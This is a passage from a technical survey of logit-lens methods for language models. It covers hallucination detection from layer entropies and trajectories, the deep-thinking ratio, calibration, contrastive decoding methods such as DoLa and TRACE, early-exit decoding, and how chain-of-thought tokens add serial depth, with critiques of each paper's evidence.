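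The first term is the similarity between the model's last hidden state and the document tokens that receive the most attention. The second is how much the feed-forward networks change the logit-lens distribution, and λ puts the two on the same scale. Across four models, the score ranked the correct document above the altered one in 79% of cases on average. Asking the model for a confidence score did so in only about 20% of cases, which is below chance, probably because a model often gave both documents the same whole number and ties did not count as wins.

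### Entropy alone

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used only entropy as a feature. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the attention output, the feed-forward network's output and the hidden state, and measured the entropy of each result. This gives 84 numbers for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. They then trained a small neural network on these numbers to separate supported answers from hallucinated ones.

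They used these two models and Llama 3 8B on four question-answering datasets, with up to 10,000 examples each, half of them hallucinated. The entropy features had an average AUROC of 0.91 over the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The strongest earlier method, which tracks how each layer updates the hidden state, averaged 0.79, output entropy 0.68 and perplexity 0.63. The entropy features scored highest in every combination except Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where they scored 0.81 and a hidden-state classifier scored 0.83. Adding either the attention or the feed-forward entropies to the hidden-state entropies improved every result, while repeating the hidden-state entropies three times made almost no difference.

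The method beats the output measures by a large margin, but each measure is a single number that needs no training, while the network was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset. A small classifier trained on output entropy, probability and length would be a stronger comparison, and length isn't among the six baselines. It is also unclear what the method detects. Two of the datasets come with labels that don't depend on what the model would have answered, and Yang and colleagues read the states while the model processes the finished text. Wrong answers written by someone else may be easier to detect than the model's own, especially if the wrong answers differ in style.

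### Trajectories of "True" and "False"

Layer readings can be more direct when a model must judge a statement by replying "True" or "False", because the researcher knows which tokens the model is choosing between. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) followed six words through the layers: "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". For each word, they averaged the logit-lens scores of its variants, such as "true" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space. This gives six numbers per layer, or 192 for the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. A small network uses these numbers to estimate whether the statement is true.

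The data consist of 6,084 statements in six domains, such as cities and scientific facts. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, reports accuracy rather than AUROC. In the table, the hidden-state probe uses its best layer, and the trajectories stop at the layer in brackets. Layers are counted from 0.

| Model | Model's own answer | Hidden-state probe | Logit trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
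| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% (20) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% (20) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% (24) |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% (28) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% (25) |

The trajectories nearly match the probe using a small fraction of its inputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, they improve only slightly on the model's own answers, with about seven more statements per thousand classified correctly, and the gain is similar for Qwen2.5 7B. The large gain for the smallest model is more interesting, because its answers are no better than guessing even though its layers contain enough information to get almost three-quarters of the statements right.

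In most of the models, the trajectories stop well before the last layer, so the classifier could make its prediction before the model answers. Lee and Yoshinaga also found that the "True" words tended to rise earlier than the "False" words regardless of the final answer, and that the gap between the two groups was narrower when the model was wrong. However, a narrow gap at the last layer is just low output confidence. The published comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline, a classifier trained on the same six logits at the final layer only.

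### The deep-thinking ratio

For long reasoning, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, proposed a measure that needs no trained classifier. The *deep-thinking ratio* is the share of generated tokens whose logit-lens distribution comes close to the final one only in the last layers. Write q(l, t) for the lens distribution at layer l and token t, and p(t) for the model's output there. The distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no token in common:

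D(l, t) = H((q(l, t) + p(t)) / 2) − ½ H(q(l, t)) − ½ H(p(t))

c(t) = the first layer l at which D(l, t) ≤ g

ratio = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ ρL, rounded up) / (number of tokens)

The standard settings are g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. In a 36-layer model, ρL is 30.6, so a token counts as deep if it first comes within 0.5 bits of the output at layer 31 or later. The published formula for q omits the final normalisation, as Yan's does.

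Chen and colleagues call c(t) a strict settling layer because it uses the lowest distance so far, but that minimum first falls below g at the same layer as the distance itself, so the prediction doesn't have to stay close afterwards. Suppose that in a ten-layer model the distances are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.45, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Under the published rule, c(t) is 6 and the token doesn't count as deep. If the distance had to stay below 0.5, the settling layer would be 9 and the token would count. The paper also wrongly associates a lower ρ with a lower ratio. Lowering ρ adds layers to the deep region, so it can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged.

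### How well the ratio tracks accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested four reasoning models in eight settings: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each generated 25 answers per question on three sets of competition maths problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sorted the answers into five equal groups by each measure and correlated that measure with accuracy across the groups.

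| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy over 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (distance of the output from a uniform distribution) | 0.605 |
| Shortness (minus the number of tokens) | 0.594 |
| Negative output entropy | 0.571 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |

The ratio has the highest average and is negative in only two of the 32 combinations. Its lead over shortness comes entirely from one setting, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer answers were usually better. Without that setting's four results, the average is 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the ratio. The ratio's advantage is its more consistent direction, because whether shorter answers are better depends on the model and its effort level.

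Correlations across five groups are also a weak measure of prediction. They show how closely accuracy follows a straight line but not how steep the line is, so accuracies of 70.1%, 70.2%, 70.3%, 70.4% and 70.5% in evenly spaced groups would give a perfect correlation of 1. With only five points, a single correlation must be about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The correlation also depends on the scale of the measure. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the mean log-probability, so the two measures rank answers identically and should produce the same five groups, yet their average correlations are 0.22 and 0.53. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would give both measures the same score.

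Since the groups mix answers to different questions, the ratio may partly measure question difficulty. Easy questions tend to get short, correct answers, and a short answer may have a higher ratio simply because it contains less routine text. This explanation fits one published pair of answers to the same problem, in which the correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. When GPT-OSS-120B ran at a higher effort level, its ratio fell and its accuracy rose, so Chen and colleagues caution that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes.

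The correlation also depends on the distance used. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, one of the maths sets, replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.87 to −0.70.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers to a question and take a majority vote. Chen and colleagues' method, Think@n, starts 48 answers, computes the ratio on the first 50 tokens of each, and drops the half with the lower ratios. It then completes the other 24 and takes a majority vote among them. Because Think@n compares answers to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain its results.

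With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the method scored 94.7% on AIME 2025 and used 49% fewer tokens than a vote among all 48 answers, which scored 92.7%. Across two models and four datasets, it always matched or beat the full vote, with a largest gain of 3.4 points. It also beat selection by self-certainty in seven of the eight comparisons, using similar compute.

Almost all of the saving comes from finishing 24 answers instead of 48, and a random half would save just as much. The main comparison doesn't include a random half, so part of Think@n's accuracy may come from voting alone. The differences in accuracy are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of two percentage points, averaged over ten trials, is less than one problem. The paper reports 92.7% for the full vote in one table and 90.0% in another, for what seems to be the same setting, and that gap is larger than the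 two-point difference. The 50-token prefix scored best of the lengths tried on AIME 2025, so the score there is probably a little too high. The comparison with self-certainty is stronger evidence that the ratio helps, though it is strange that 50 tokens, under 1% of a typical answer, would be enough.

### The objection that too many tokens count

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, object that the measure selects too many tokens to identify the important steps in reasoning. In three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 46% to 76% of generated tokens counted as deep. The most frequent deep tokens were spaces, punctuation and words such as "the". This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose example shows words like "and" and "is" converging early and the tokens after "=" converging late.

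The two groups measured slightly different things. Yauw and colleagues kept the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85, but they applied the final normalisation and required the distance to stay below the threshold. The second change can only increase the number of deep tokens. Also, commas are frequent everywhere, so a list of the most frequent deep tokens is bound to include them. It would be more informative to compare the share of commas that are deep with the share of numbers that are.

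The objection is still a good reason not to treat each deep token as a moment of hard thinking. It applies less to using the ratio to score whole answers, because a ratio that averages 60% can predict accuracy well if it is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### A high error rate among the flagged tokens

Rathi ran Qwen3-0.6B on sentences from news, science, stories, social media and code, and tracked the rank of the correct next token through the layers. In a pattern the study calls Late Rise, the correct token climbs towards the top only in the last quarter of the layers, for example from rank 5,000 to rank 50. The model's predictions were wrong in 86.1% of these cases, even though the study used soft scoring, which also accepted synonyms and words with similar embeddings.

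This figure is the error rate among flagged tokens. The share of all errors that the flag catches also depends on how many tokens it flags and how many are wrong overall:

share of errors caught = (error rate among flagged × share flagged) / overall error rate

Suppose the flag marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and 861 of those are wrong. The overall error rates below are invented.

| Overall error rate | Wrong tokens | Share of errors caught | Error rate among flagged, relative to overall |
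|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 86% | 8.6 times |
| 60% | 6,000 | 14% | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 8,000 | 11% | 1.1 times |

The flag is excellent in the first row but hardly better than marking tokens at random in the last. The LayerLens results are probably closer to the lower rows, because predicting the exact next word is hard for a model this small. For about 60% of the study's tokens, the correct token never ranked first at any layer. Late Rise tokens made up 16.6% of the total, so with an overall error rate of 60% they would contain about 24% of the errors.

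Rathi also combined three features of each trajectory into an uncertainty score with an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.778 for the output probability. But all three features describe the rank of the correct token, which is unknown during generation. The most heavily weighted one is the share of layers in which the correct token is in the top ten, so the score already uses much of the information it is meant to predict. Even so, when the output probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, the score did much worse than that probability (AUROC 0.60 against 0.84). To warn of errors during decoding, the score would have to use the rank of the token the model chooses instead.

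### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs a *calibrated* score, meaning that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right, for example. The usual check sorts answers into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its accuracy. If 100 answers average 0.9 and 70 are right, the predictor is overconfident by 20 percentage points in that group. Liu and colleagues ran this check on the confidence that models state when asked, and found every model they tested overconfident on both datasets.

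Fitting a simple curve from score to accuracy on held-out answers can fix a badly calibrated score, but the fix works only while the error rate stays the same. Yang and colleagues trained on data in which half of the answers were wrong. Suppose a classifier like theirs gives an answer a calibrated 80% chance of being wrong, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a system where only 10% of answers are wrong, and right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, the correct odds are 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44 to 1, or a 31% chance. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a rule that rejects every answer with a score of 80% would now reject mostly correct ones.

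### New data and new models

Testing on unseen questions from the same dataset is the weakest test of transfer, because the new questions share the format, topics and error rate of the old ones. The main results of Liu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues include only this test. A stronger test is to train the classifier on several domains and test it on another. Lee and Yoshinaga did this for each of their six domains in turn, so their table shows accuracy on topics the classifier hadn't seen, although every statement had the same true-or-false format.

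The next step would be to train on one dataset and test on another, for example from TriviaQA to MMLU. Performance would probably drop. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the measure of feed-forward activity reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only about 0.54 on MMLU, even with a classifier trained for each. Yang and colleagues found that the most informative layer changed with the dataset, from the early or middle layers on some tasks with a supporting text to near the top on TriviaQA. A classifier that relies on the middle layers for one dataset may therefore be using the wrong layers for another. The probes for malicious prompts described earlier failed in a similar way on new collections.

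Transfer between models is harder still, because a classifier trained on readings from 28 layers can't accept readings from 42. Converting layers to relative depth would solve that problem, but entropy curves have different shapes in different model families, so the same reading can mean different things. All three of these studies trained a new classifier for each model, so "works on six models" means that the same training procedure produced a working classifier for each of the six. The deep-thinking ratio needs no training and can be computed for any open model, but an operator would still need answers already marked right or wrong to find out what counts as a high ratio for that model at that effort level.

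## Changing the decoded token or stopping early from layer readings

A correctness classifier leaves the answer unchanged, but other methods use layer readings to replace the chosen token or to stop the computation before the last layer. Contrasting layers to choose a different token helps if the upper layers add facts that the lower ones lack, but stopping early is safe only if the upper layers add nothing that would change the token.

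### Contrasting an earlier layer with the last

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, introduced the best-known method of contrasting layers. For each new token, it takes four steps:

1. Run all the layers, and keep only the tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.
2. Apply the logit lens to a range of earlier layers, and pick the layer M whose distribution has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final one.
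3. Give each remaining token v the score log p(v) − log q(M, v).
4. Apply the softmax to the scores and choose the next token from the result.

The range of layers in step 2 is adjustable. For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues tried the lower and upper halves of the stack and kept whichever did better on validation data. They used only even-numbered layers to save time.

In the paper's illustration, the correct answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State, and "Seattle" is a plausible wrong answer. The probabilities below are invented.

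| Token | Last layer | Earlier layer | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 18% |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 82% |

The softmax undoes the logarithm, so the new probabilities are proportional to the ratios 0.9 and 4. Once a token passes the filter in step 1, only its ratio matters. Suppose "Tacoma" has a probability of 0.05 at the last layer and 0.005 at the earlier one. It just passes the cutoff of 0.045, and its score of 2.30 beats both other tokens despite its low probability at the last layer. The filter protects confident predictions. If the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the output can't change.

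### What the contrast assumes about depth

DoLa treats a late rise in a token's probability as a sign of factual knowledge, and early support as a sign that the token is merely plausible. Chuang and colleagues based this on LLaMA-7B's answer to a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The intermediate distributions stayed far from the final one even in the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but came close to it from the middle layers onwards for words such as "was" and "the". However, the prediction might change just as late for a wrong name as for a right one, since names tend to settle later than function words.

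The contrast can introduce an error when earlier layers favour the correct token and a wrong token gains probability only in later layers. If the tokens in the table's two rows were swapped, the same arithmetic would replace a correct "Olympia" with "Seattle". When the earlier layer gives both tokens the same probability, the contrast doesn't change their order, because it subtracts the same amount from each. Choosing the layer that differs most from the last probably makes such ties more common, since it favours layers where the logit lens doesn't work at all.

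Chuang and colleagues tested their method on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions often answered with common misconceptions. On MC1, the share of questions where the model gives the best true answer the highest score, the 7B model rose from 25.6% to 32.2%. The larger models barely changed, and the 33B model fell from 31.7% to 30.5%. On MC2, the share of the total score that goes to true answers, every model gained at least 12 points. With the method, models also tended to repeat earlier sentences in long chains of thought, so the researchers added a repetition penalty.

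### Independent tests of DoLa

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that a scoring error had inflated the MC2 results. To score an answer of several tokens, Chuang and colleagues added up the raw scores from step 3 without applying the softmax in step 4. Those scores are log ratios, which can be positive, unlike log-probabilities, so an answer can score higher simply because it has more tokens. With the softmax applied, LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 41% to 52% instead of 64%, about half the original gain.

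Da Silva and colleagues then tested ten models, using the best layer range and filter they found for each. The table shows percentage scores without and with DoLa.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 / 32 | 41 / 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 / 26 | 37 / 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 / 29 | 43 / 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 / 32 | 49 / 49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 / 35 | 56 / 56 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 / 37 | 58 / 51 |
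| Qwen 2 72B | 44 / 39 | 63 / 46 |

Scores for Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B didn't change either, and Llama 2 70B lost three points on MC1. On a second test, in which the model must pick the true continuation of a news text, only the Llama 1 model gained clearly, and Pythia lost three points. The original result therefore seems specific to the models that Chuang and colleagues used.

The layer trajectories suggest a reason. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer, so early readings barely distinguished the two and couldn't help choose between them.

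Later methods still use a contrast but change what they compare. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a single contrast layer can't suit every candidate token, so it measures how each token's probability grows across layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the layer. *PruneCD* (2025) replaces the early reading with the output of a copy of the model that has some layers removed. This avoids reading an intermediate state directly, which may help where the logit lens gives nonsense, but it still assumes that the weaker prediction's errors are useful for the contrast.

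### How TRACE chooses a correction

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that no fixed contrast can work because the right answer can stop being the model's favourite in different ways. When asked what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name, one model favoured "cats can't ask" at an intermediate layer but "catnip" at the last. On another question, the right answer was strongest in the earliest layers and weakened steadily after that. TRACE therefore examines the trajectory across layers before it picks a correction.

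It doesn't generate text. It needs a list of candidate answers and chooses one of them:

1. Run the model once on the prompt with each candidate. At every layer, including the embedding, score the candidate by the average logit-lens log-probability of its tokens.
2. In the upper half of the stack, excluding the top, subtract each layer's average score from its candidates' scores. Then estimate how many independent patterns the resulting table contains, using d = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table multiplied by its transpose. If every layer ranks the candidates by the same pattern, only stronger, weaker or reversed, d is 1.
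3. If d is above 1.0015, find the layer with the largest gap between its top two candidates relative to its entropy. Adopt that layer's favourite if the last layer is uncertain enough and some layer in the upper half has a gap more than 2.7 times as large as the last layer's.
4. If d is 1.0015 or less, look up a constant for the model, computed once from its weights. When the constant is above 1, combine the last layer's scores b with a second set t, which mixes in readings from intermediate layers.
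5. When the constant is 1 or less, keep the last layer's choice unless its best candidate averages a probability below 1/e (about 37%) per token. In that case, use the scores from the embedding.

In step 4, TRACE makes a change only if t separates its top two candidates more widely than b does. It then uses t alone if t raises the score of the last layer's top candidate, and 2b − t if it doesn't.

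The threshold in step 2 is so close to 1 that d exceeds it even when the second pattern has less than a thousandth of the first one's strength. With two candidates, d is always exactly 1, so in practice the rule mostly separates questions with two candidates from questions with more. About 95% of the TruthfulQA questions went to step 3, while every question from HaluEval, a two-candidate benchmark of hallucinations, went to step 4 or 5.

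### TRACE's gains and failures

Ranade tested 15 models, from Gemma 3 1B to GPT-OSS-120B, on TruthfulQA and on HaluEval's question-answering and summary tasks, with the same settings throughout. MC1 and MC2 rose in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark. MC1 rose by an average of 12.3 points overall, with average gains of 6.7 on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on HaluEval questions and 17.0 on HaluEval summaries.

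The largest gains are the least convincing. Choosing at random between a right and a wrong summary would score 50%, but 13 of the 15 models scored lower than that before the correction, and five still did afterwards. Scores that low suggest that something about the wrong summaries, such as their style, raises their average log-probability. TRACE may be correcting for that effect rather than recovering facts.

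The results of step 5 support this suspicion. The embedding scores rate each word of a summary using only the word before it, so they contain no information about the article. Yet for Phi-4-Reasoning, where step 5 is the only way TRACE can change a HaluEval answer, accuracy on summaries rose from 26% to 56%. This gain seems more likely to come from differences in wording between right and wrong summaries than from a return to a more reliable earlier state, which is how Ranade describes the step. Ranade excludes the embedding from step 2 because it reflects only the input token, and the same objection applies to step 5.

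The reversal in step 4 can also reject a candidate that both sets of scores favour. Suppose the last layer gives two candidates scores of −1.0 and −1.2, and the second set of scores is −2.0 and −3.0. Both sets favour the first candidate, and the second set does so by a wider gap. But because the second set lowers that candidate's score, TRACE computes 2b − t, which gives 0 and 0.6, and chooses the other candidate. With two candidates, the reversal can change the answer only when both sets favour the same one. This may well raise accuracy on a benchmark where the favoured candidate is usually wrong, but one wouldn't expect it from a method that recovers evidence from intermediate layers.

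The TruthfulQA results are better evidence for the method. Gains there ranged from 1.7 to 13.3 points, and most of the changes came from step 3, which uses a trained layer's ranking. Applying step 3 to every question lowered the average MC1 score by 3.1 points and made 25 of the 45 combinations worse, so the conditions for applying it matter. Ignoring the model constant and always mixing scores in step 4 made eight combinations worse.

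TRACE also failed on some individual questions. All 15 models wrongly accepted the premise of a question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. TRACE corrected 12 of their answers, left those of Gemma 3 4B and 27B unchanged, and replaced a DeepSeek model's answer with another false one.

The grid compares TRACE only with each model's uncorrected scores, so it doesn't show whether TRACE beats DoLa on the same questions. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, TRACE took 1.33 to 3.42 times as long as ordinary scoring, averaging 2.27 times. An application that generates free text would also have to produce the candidates first.

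### Deciding when to stop

*Early exit* uses layer readings to save time. After each layer, a rule computes a confidence value. If the value reaches a threshold, the model outputs the top token of that layer's reading and skips the remaining layers.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, compared three confidence values in a method called CALM:

- the gap between the two highest probabilities in the layer's reading
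- the cosine similarity between the current hidden state and the previous one
- the output of a linear classifier, trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final one

The three-token model from the section on lenses shows how the first can fail. The gap between its top two tokens is 0.13 at layer 1, 0.10 at layer 2 and 0.76 at layer 3. With a threshold of 0.1, the model would stop at layer 1 and output B, while the full model outputs A. With a threshold of 0.5, it would output A but would not stop until layer 3, which saves no computation.

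One wrong token can also change everything the model writes after it. Schuster and colleagues found that errors near the start of a text did more damage than later ones, so they made the threshold strict at first and then relaxed it:

threshold(t) = 0.9λ + 0.1 · exp(−τt/N)

Here t is the position in the output, N is the maximum length, and λ and τ are settings. The value of λ was chosen on calibration prompts, using a statistical test to keep the average difference from the full model's output below a chosen tolerance with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers the average over similar prompts, so a single output can still differ a lot.

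Using fewer layers can still take more arithmetic, because each reading of the first kind uses the whole unembedding matrix. In Llama 3 8B, that matrix has about 525 million weights (128,256 tokens times 4,096 numbers), while a whole layer has about 218 million. A rule that applies the lens after every layer would do more arithmetic for the readings than for the layers. In one of CALM's settings for news summaries, stopping based on the probability gap cut the average from 8 layers to 5.7 but more than doubled the arithmetic. The estimated speed still rose by a factor of 1.41, because the hardware can start on the next layer while it computes the reading. The trained classifier used 7.2 layers on average and gave almost the same speed-up, 1.42.

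### The missing hidden states

If a token exits at layer 10, it has no hidden states from layer 11 upwards. A later token that continues to layer 20 still has to attend to the earlier token at those layers, which requires two projections of the earlier token's hidden states, called keys and values. Software normally caches these projections, but it has nothing to cache for the skipped layers.

| Remedy | Drawback |
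|---|---|
| Copy the exit state upwards and let each layer compute its own keys and values | The copied state is only an approximation |
| Copy the exit layer's keys and values unchanged | They don't fit the projections of the higher layers |
| Ignore tokens whose entries are missing | Later tokens lose part of the context |
| Save the exit state and run the skipped layers when a later token needs them | Some of the saved work comes back |
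| Never let a token use more layers than the tokens before it | A hard token late in the text can't use the full model |

Schuster and colleagues tested the first two. They trained an 8-layer T5 model to make predictions at every layer and let it exit early only when its top token matched the final layer's, so any loss in quality had to come from the missing states. Copying hidden states barely lowered the model's summarization score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, from 38.32 for the full model to 38.24. Copying keys and values lowered it to 23.02. At least in a small model trained for early exit, quality therefore depends heavily on what is copied.

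Most remedies in use in 2026 trade speed against flexibility. *River-LLM* (2026) reports that forbidding later tokens to go deeper is faster than copying states, but restricts where tokens can exit. *PELM* (2026) saves intermediate states so that the model can resume from the deepest layer a token reached instead of starting again from the first. *FlexEE* (2026), designed for models too large to keep in fast memory, also saves the exit state. It postpones filling the cache, because doing so immediately would require loading the layers that the exit was supposed to avoid.

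### Letting the full model check

The full model can verify early predictions before they become part of the output. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models to predict well from lower layers by randomly skipping layers, later ones more often, and training the output step to predict from the state after every layer. During generation, the lower layers draft several tokens one after another. The remaining layers then process the whole draft at once. The model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the full model's prediction, and replaces that token with the prediction.

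To illustrate the saving with invented numbers, suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first eight layers and checks them with the other 24. For a single user, much of the running time goes into loading each layer's weights, so running a layer on four tokens takes roughly as long as running it on one. Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer runs and checking takes 24, for a total of 56.

| Draft tokens accepted | Tokens produced | Layer runs per token | Speed relative to the full model |
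|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 2.29 times |
| 1 | 2 | 28 | 1.14 times |
| 0 | 1 | 56 | 0.57 times |

Every token in the output still passes through all 32 layers, so this method reduces decoding time but not the amount of arithmetic. The check computes the upper layers for every accepted token, which also fills in the missing hidden states. A bad draft wastes time but doesn't change the result.

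Elhoushi and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 2.16 times on news summaries, 1.82 times on code and 2.0 times on converting requests into structured commands. These results are stronger than CALM's estimates because the full model checks every token. However, the comparison is with the full version of the retrained model, so it doesn't measure any quality lost in retraining.

### What an oracle knows

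Many papers estimate the potential of early exit with an *oracle*, a rule that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final one. Finding that layer requires the final prediction, and so a full pass through the model. The table compares the oracle with CALM's probability-gap rule, which had to keep the average difference from the full output below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The layer counts are averages, out of a total of eight layers.

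| Task | Oracle | CALM's rule | Estimated speed-up with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.41 times |
| English–French translation | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.01 times |
| Questions about a passage | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.63 times |

For summaries, the oracle could skip about 80% of the layers and the rule only 28%. Part of the gap comes from early predictions that match the final token but change in between. Elhoushi and colleagues found a token in Llama 1 7B's output for which the top prediction was "range" at layer 7, something else at some point between layers 22 and 26, and "range" again at the end. The oracle would stop at layer 7, although the settling layer is much higher. A rule applied at layer 7 cannot detect that the prediction will change and then change back.

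The hidden states at layer 7 determine the final prediction because the remaining layers are deterministic, but calculating that prediction exactly requires running those layers. A classifier that uses less compute can only estimate the prediction, so a rule for stopping early must either run some unnecessary layers or make some errors.

Even the oracle saves less computation in larger models without special training. On one coding prompt, Elhoushi and colleagues found that Llama 1 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers per token, so a perfect predictor that required no computation itself would save about 26%. The model needed all 32 layers to predict the word "for" at the start of a loop, even though it looks easy to predict.

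In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) did the same with newer models, again without retraining. Their oracle compares each layer's logits with the final logits and stops once the cosine similarity passes a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

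| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, skipping 0.18% of layers means skipping about one layer every 17 tokens, and a single logit-lens reading takes more compute than running that layer.

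Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, but their oracle exits only when the logits are similar, which is stricter than requiring the same top token. In more than half of Yan's addition problems, the chat version of Llama 3 8B ranked the correct token first by layer 28, so an oracle that required only a matching token could have skipped at least an eighth of the layers. Wei and colleagues' results show that a modern model's intermediate distributions rarely resemble its final one, but not that its top token is rarely available early.

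The study also finds that suitability for early exit generally rises with model size and falls with further pretraining and with instruction tuning. It claims that dense models are more suitable than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This claim is weaker because it rests on a comparison of one model of each kind, and the most suitable model in the table, GPT-OSS-20B, is itself a mixture of experts.

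Early exits may still work in models trained for them, a case Wei and colleagues left for future work. But in an ordinary open-weight model of about 8 billion parameters, exiting at a confidence threshold on the logit lens is unlikely to save as much computation as the readings use. Drafting tokens with the lower layers and checking them with the rest is safer, if the developer has the resources for the extra training.

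## What layer readings miss about reasoning across generated tokens

Early exit and layer contrasts both act on the computation of a single token. When a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, an accurate layer-by-layer reading at the answer token can still contain almost nothing about how the model reached that answer.

### Why written tokens add serial steps

The argument follows from how information moves through the grid.

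1. As the first section explained, attention can pass a result from layer 20 to later columns only at layer 21 or above.
2. Each step that builds on an earlier result has to happen higher in the stack. In one forward pass of a model with L layers, a chain of dependent steps can cross at most L layers, however long the prompt is.
3. A written token enters the next column below layer 1, so the next pass can build on it with all L layers.
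4. After T written tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can cross (T + 1) · L layers. For a 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning, that is 3,232 layers instead of 32.

A generated token carries much less information than a hidden state. With Llama 3's vocabulary, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the 8-billion-parameter model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A result can therefore pass to higher layers with its detail intact, or be reduced to a token and processed again from the first layer.

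*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the longest path of computation between two points that a person can interpret. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a standard transformer's opaque serial depth is proportional to its number of layers if written tokens count as interpretable and hidden states don't.

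*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives formal results for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without a chain of thought, they can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of simple logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input. Deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones is outside this class. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on serial problems such as repeated squaring, especially in models with few layers.

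These proofs concern inputs of growing length, so they don't establish how many additions a particular 32-layer model can do in one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also finds that the extra power depends on the number of written steps, but notes that a transformer may not learn to use those steps effectively.

Experiments on questions that combine two facts support the first two steps of the argument. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a study in which the model retrieved the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. When the researchers copied a late state back to an earlier layer, the model correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong. Copying the state back gave the model a second pass through layers it had already used, as writing a token also does.

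### A three-step sum on the grid

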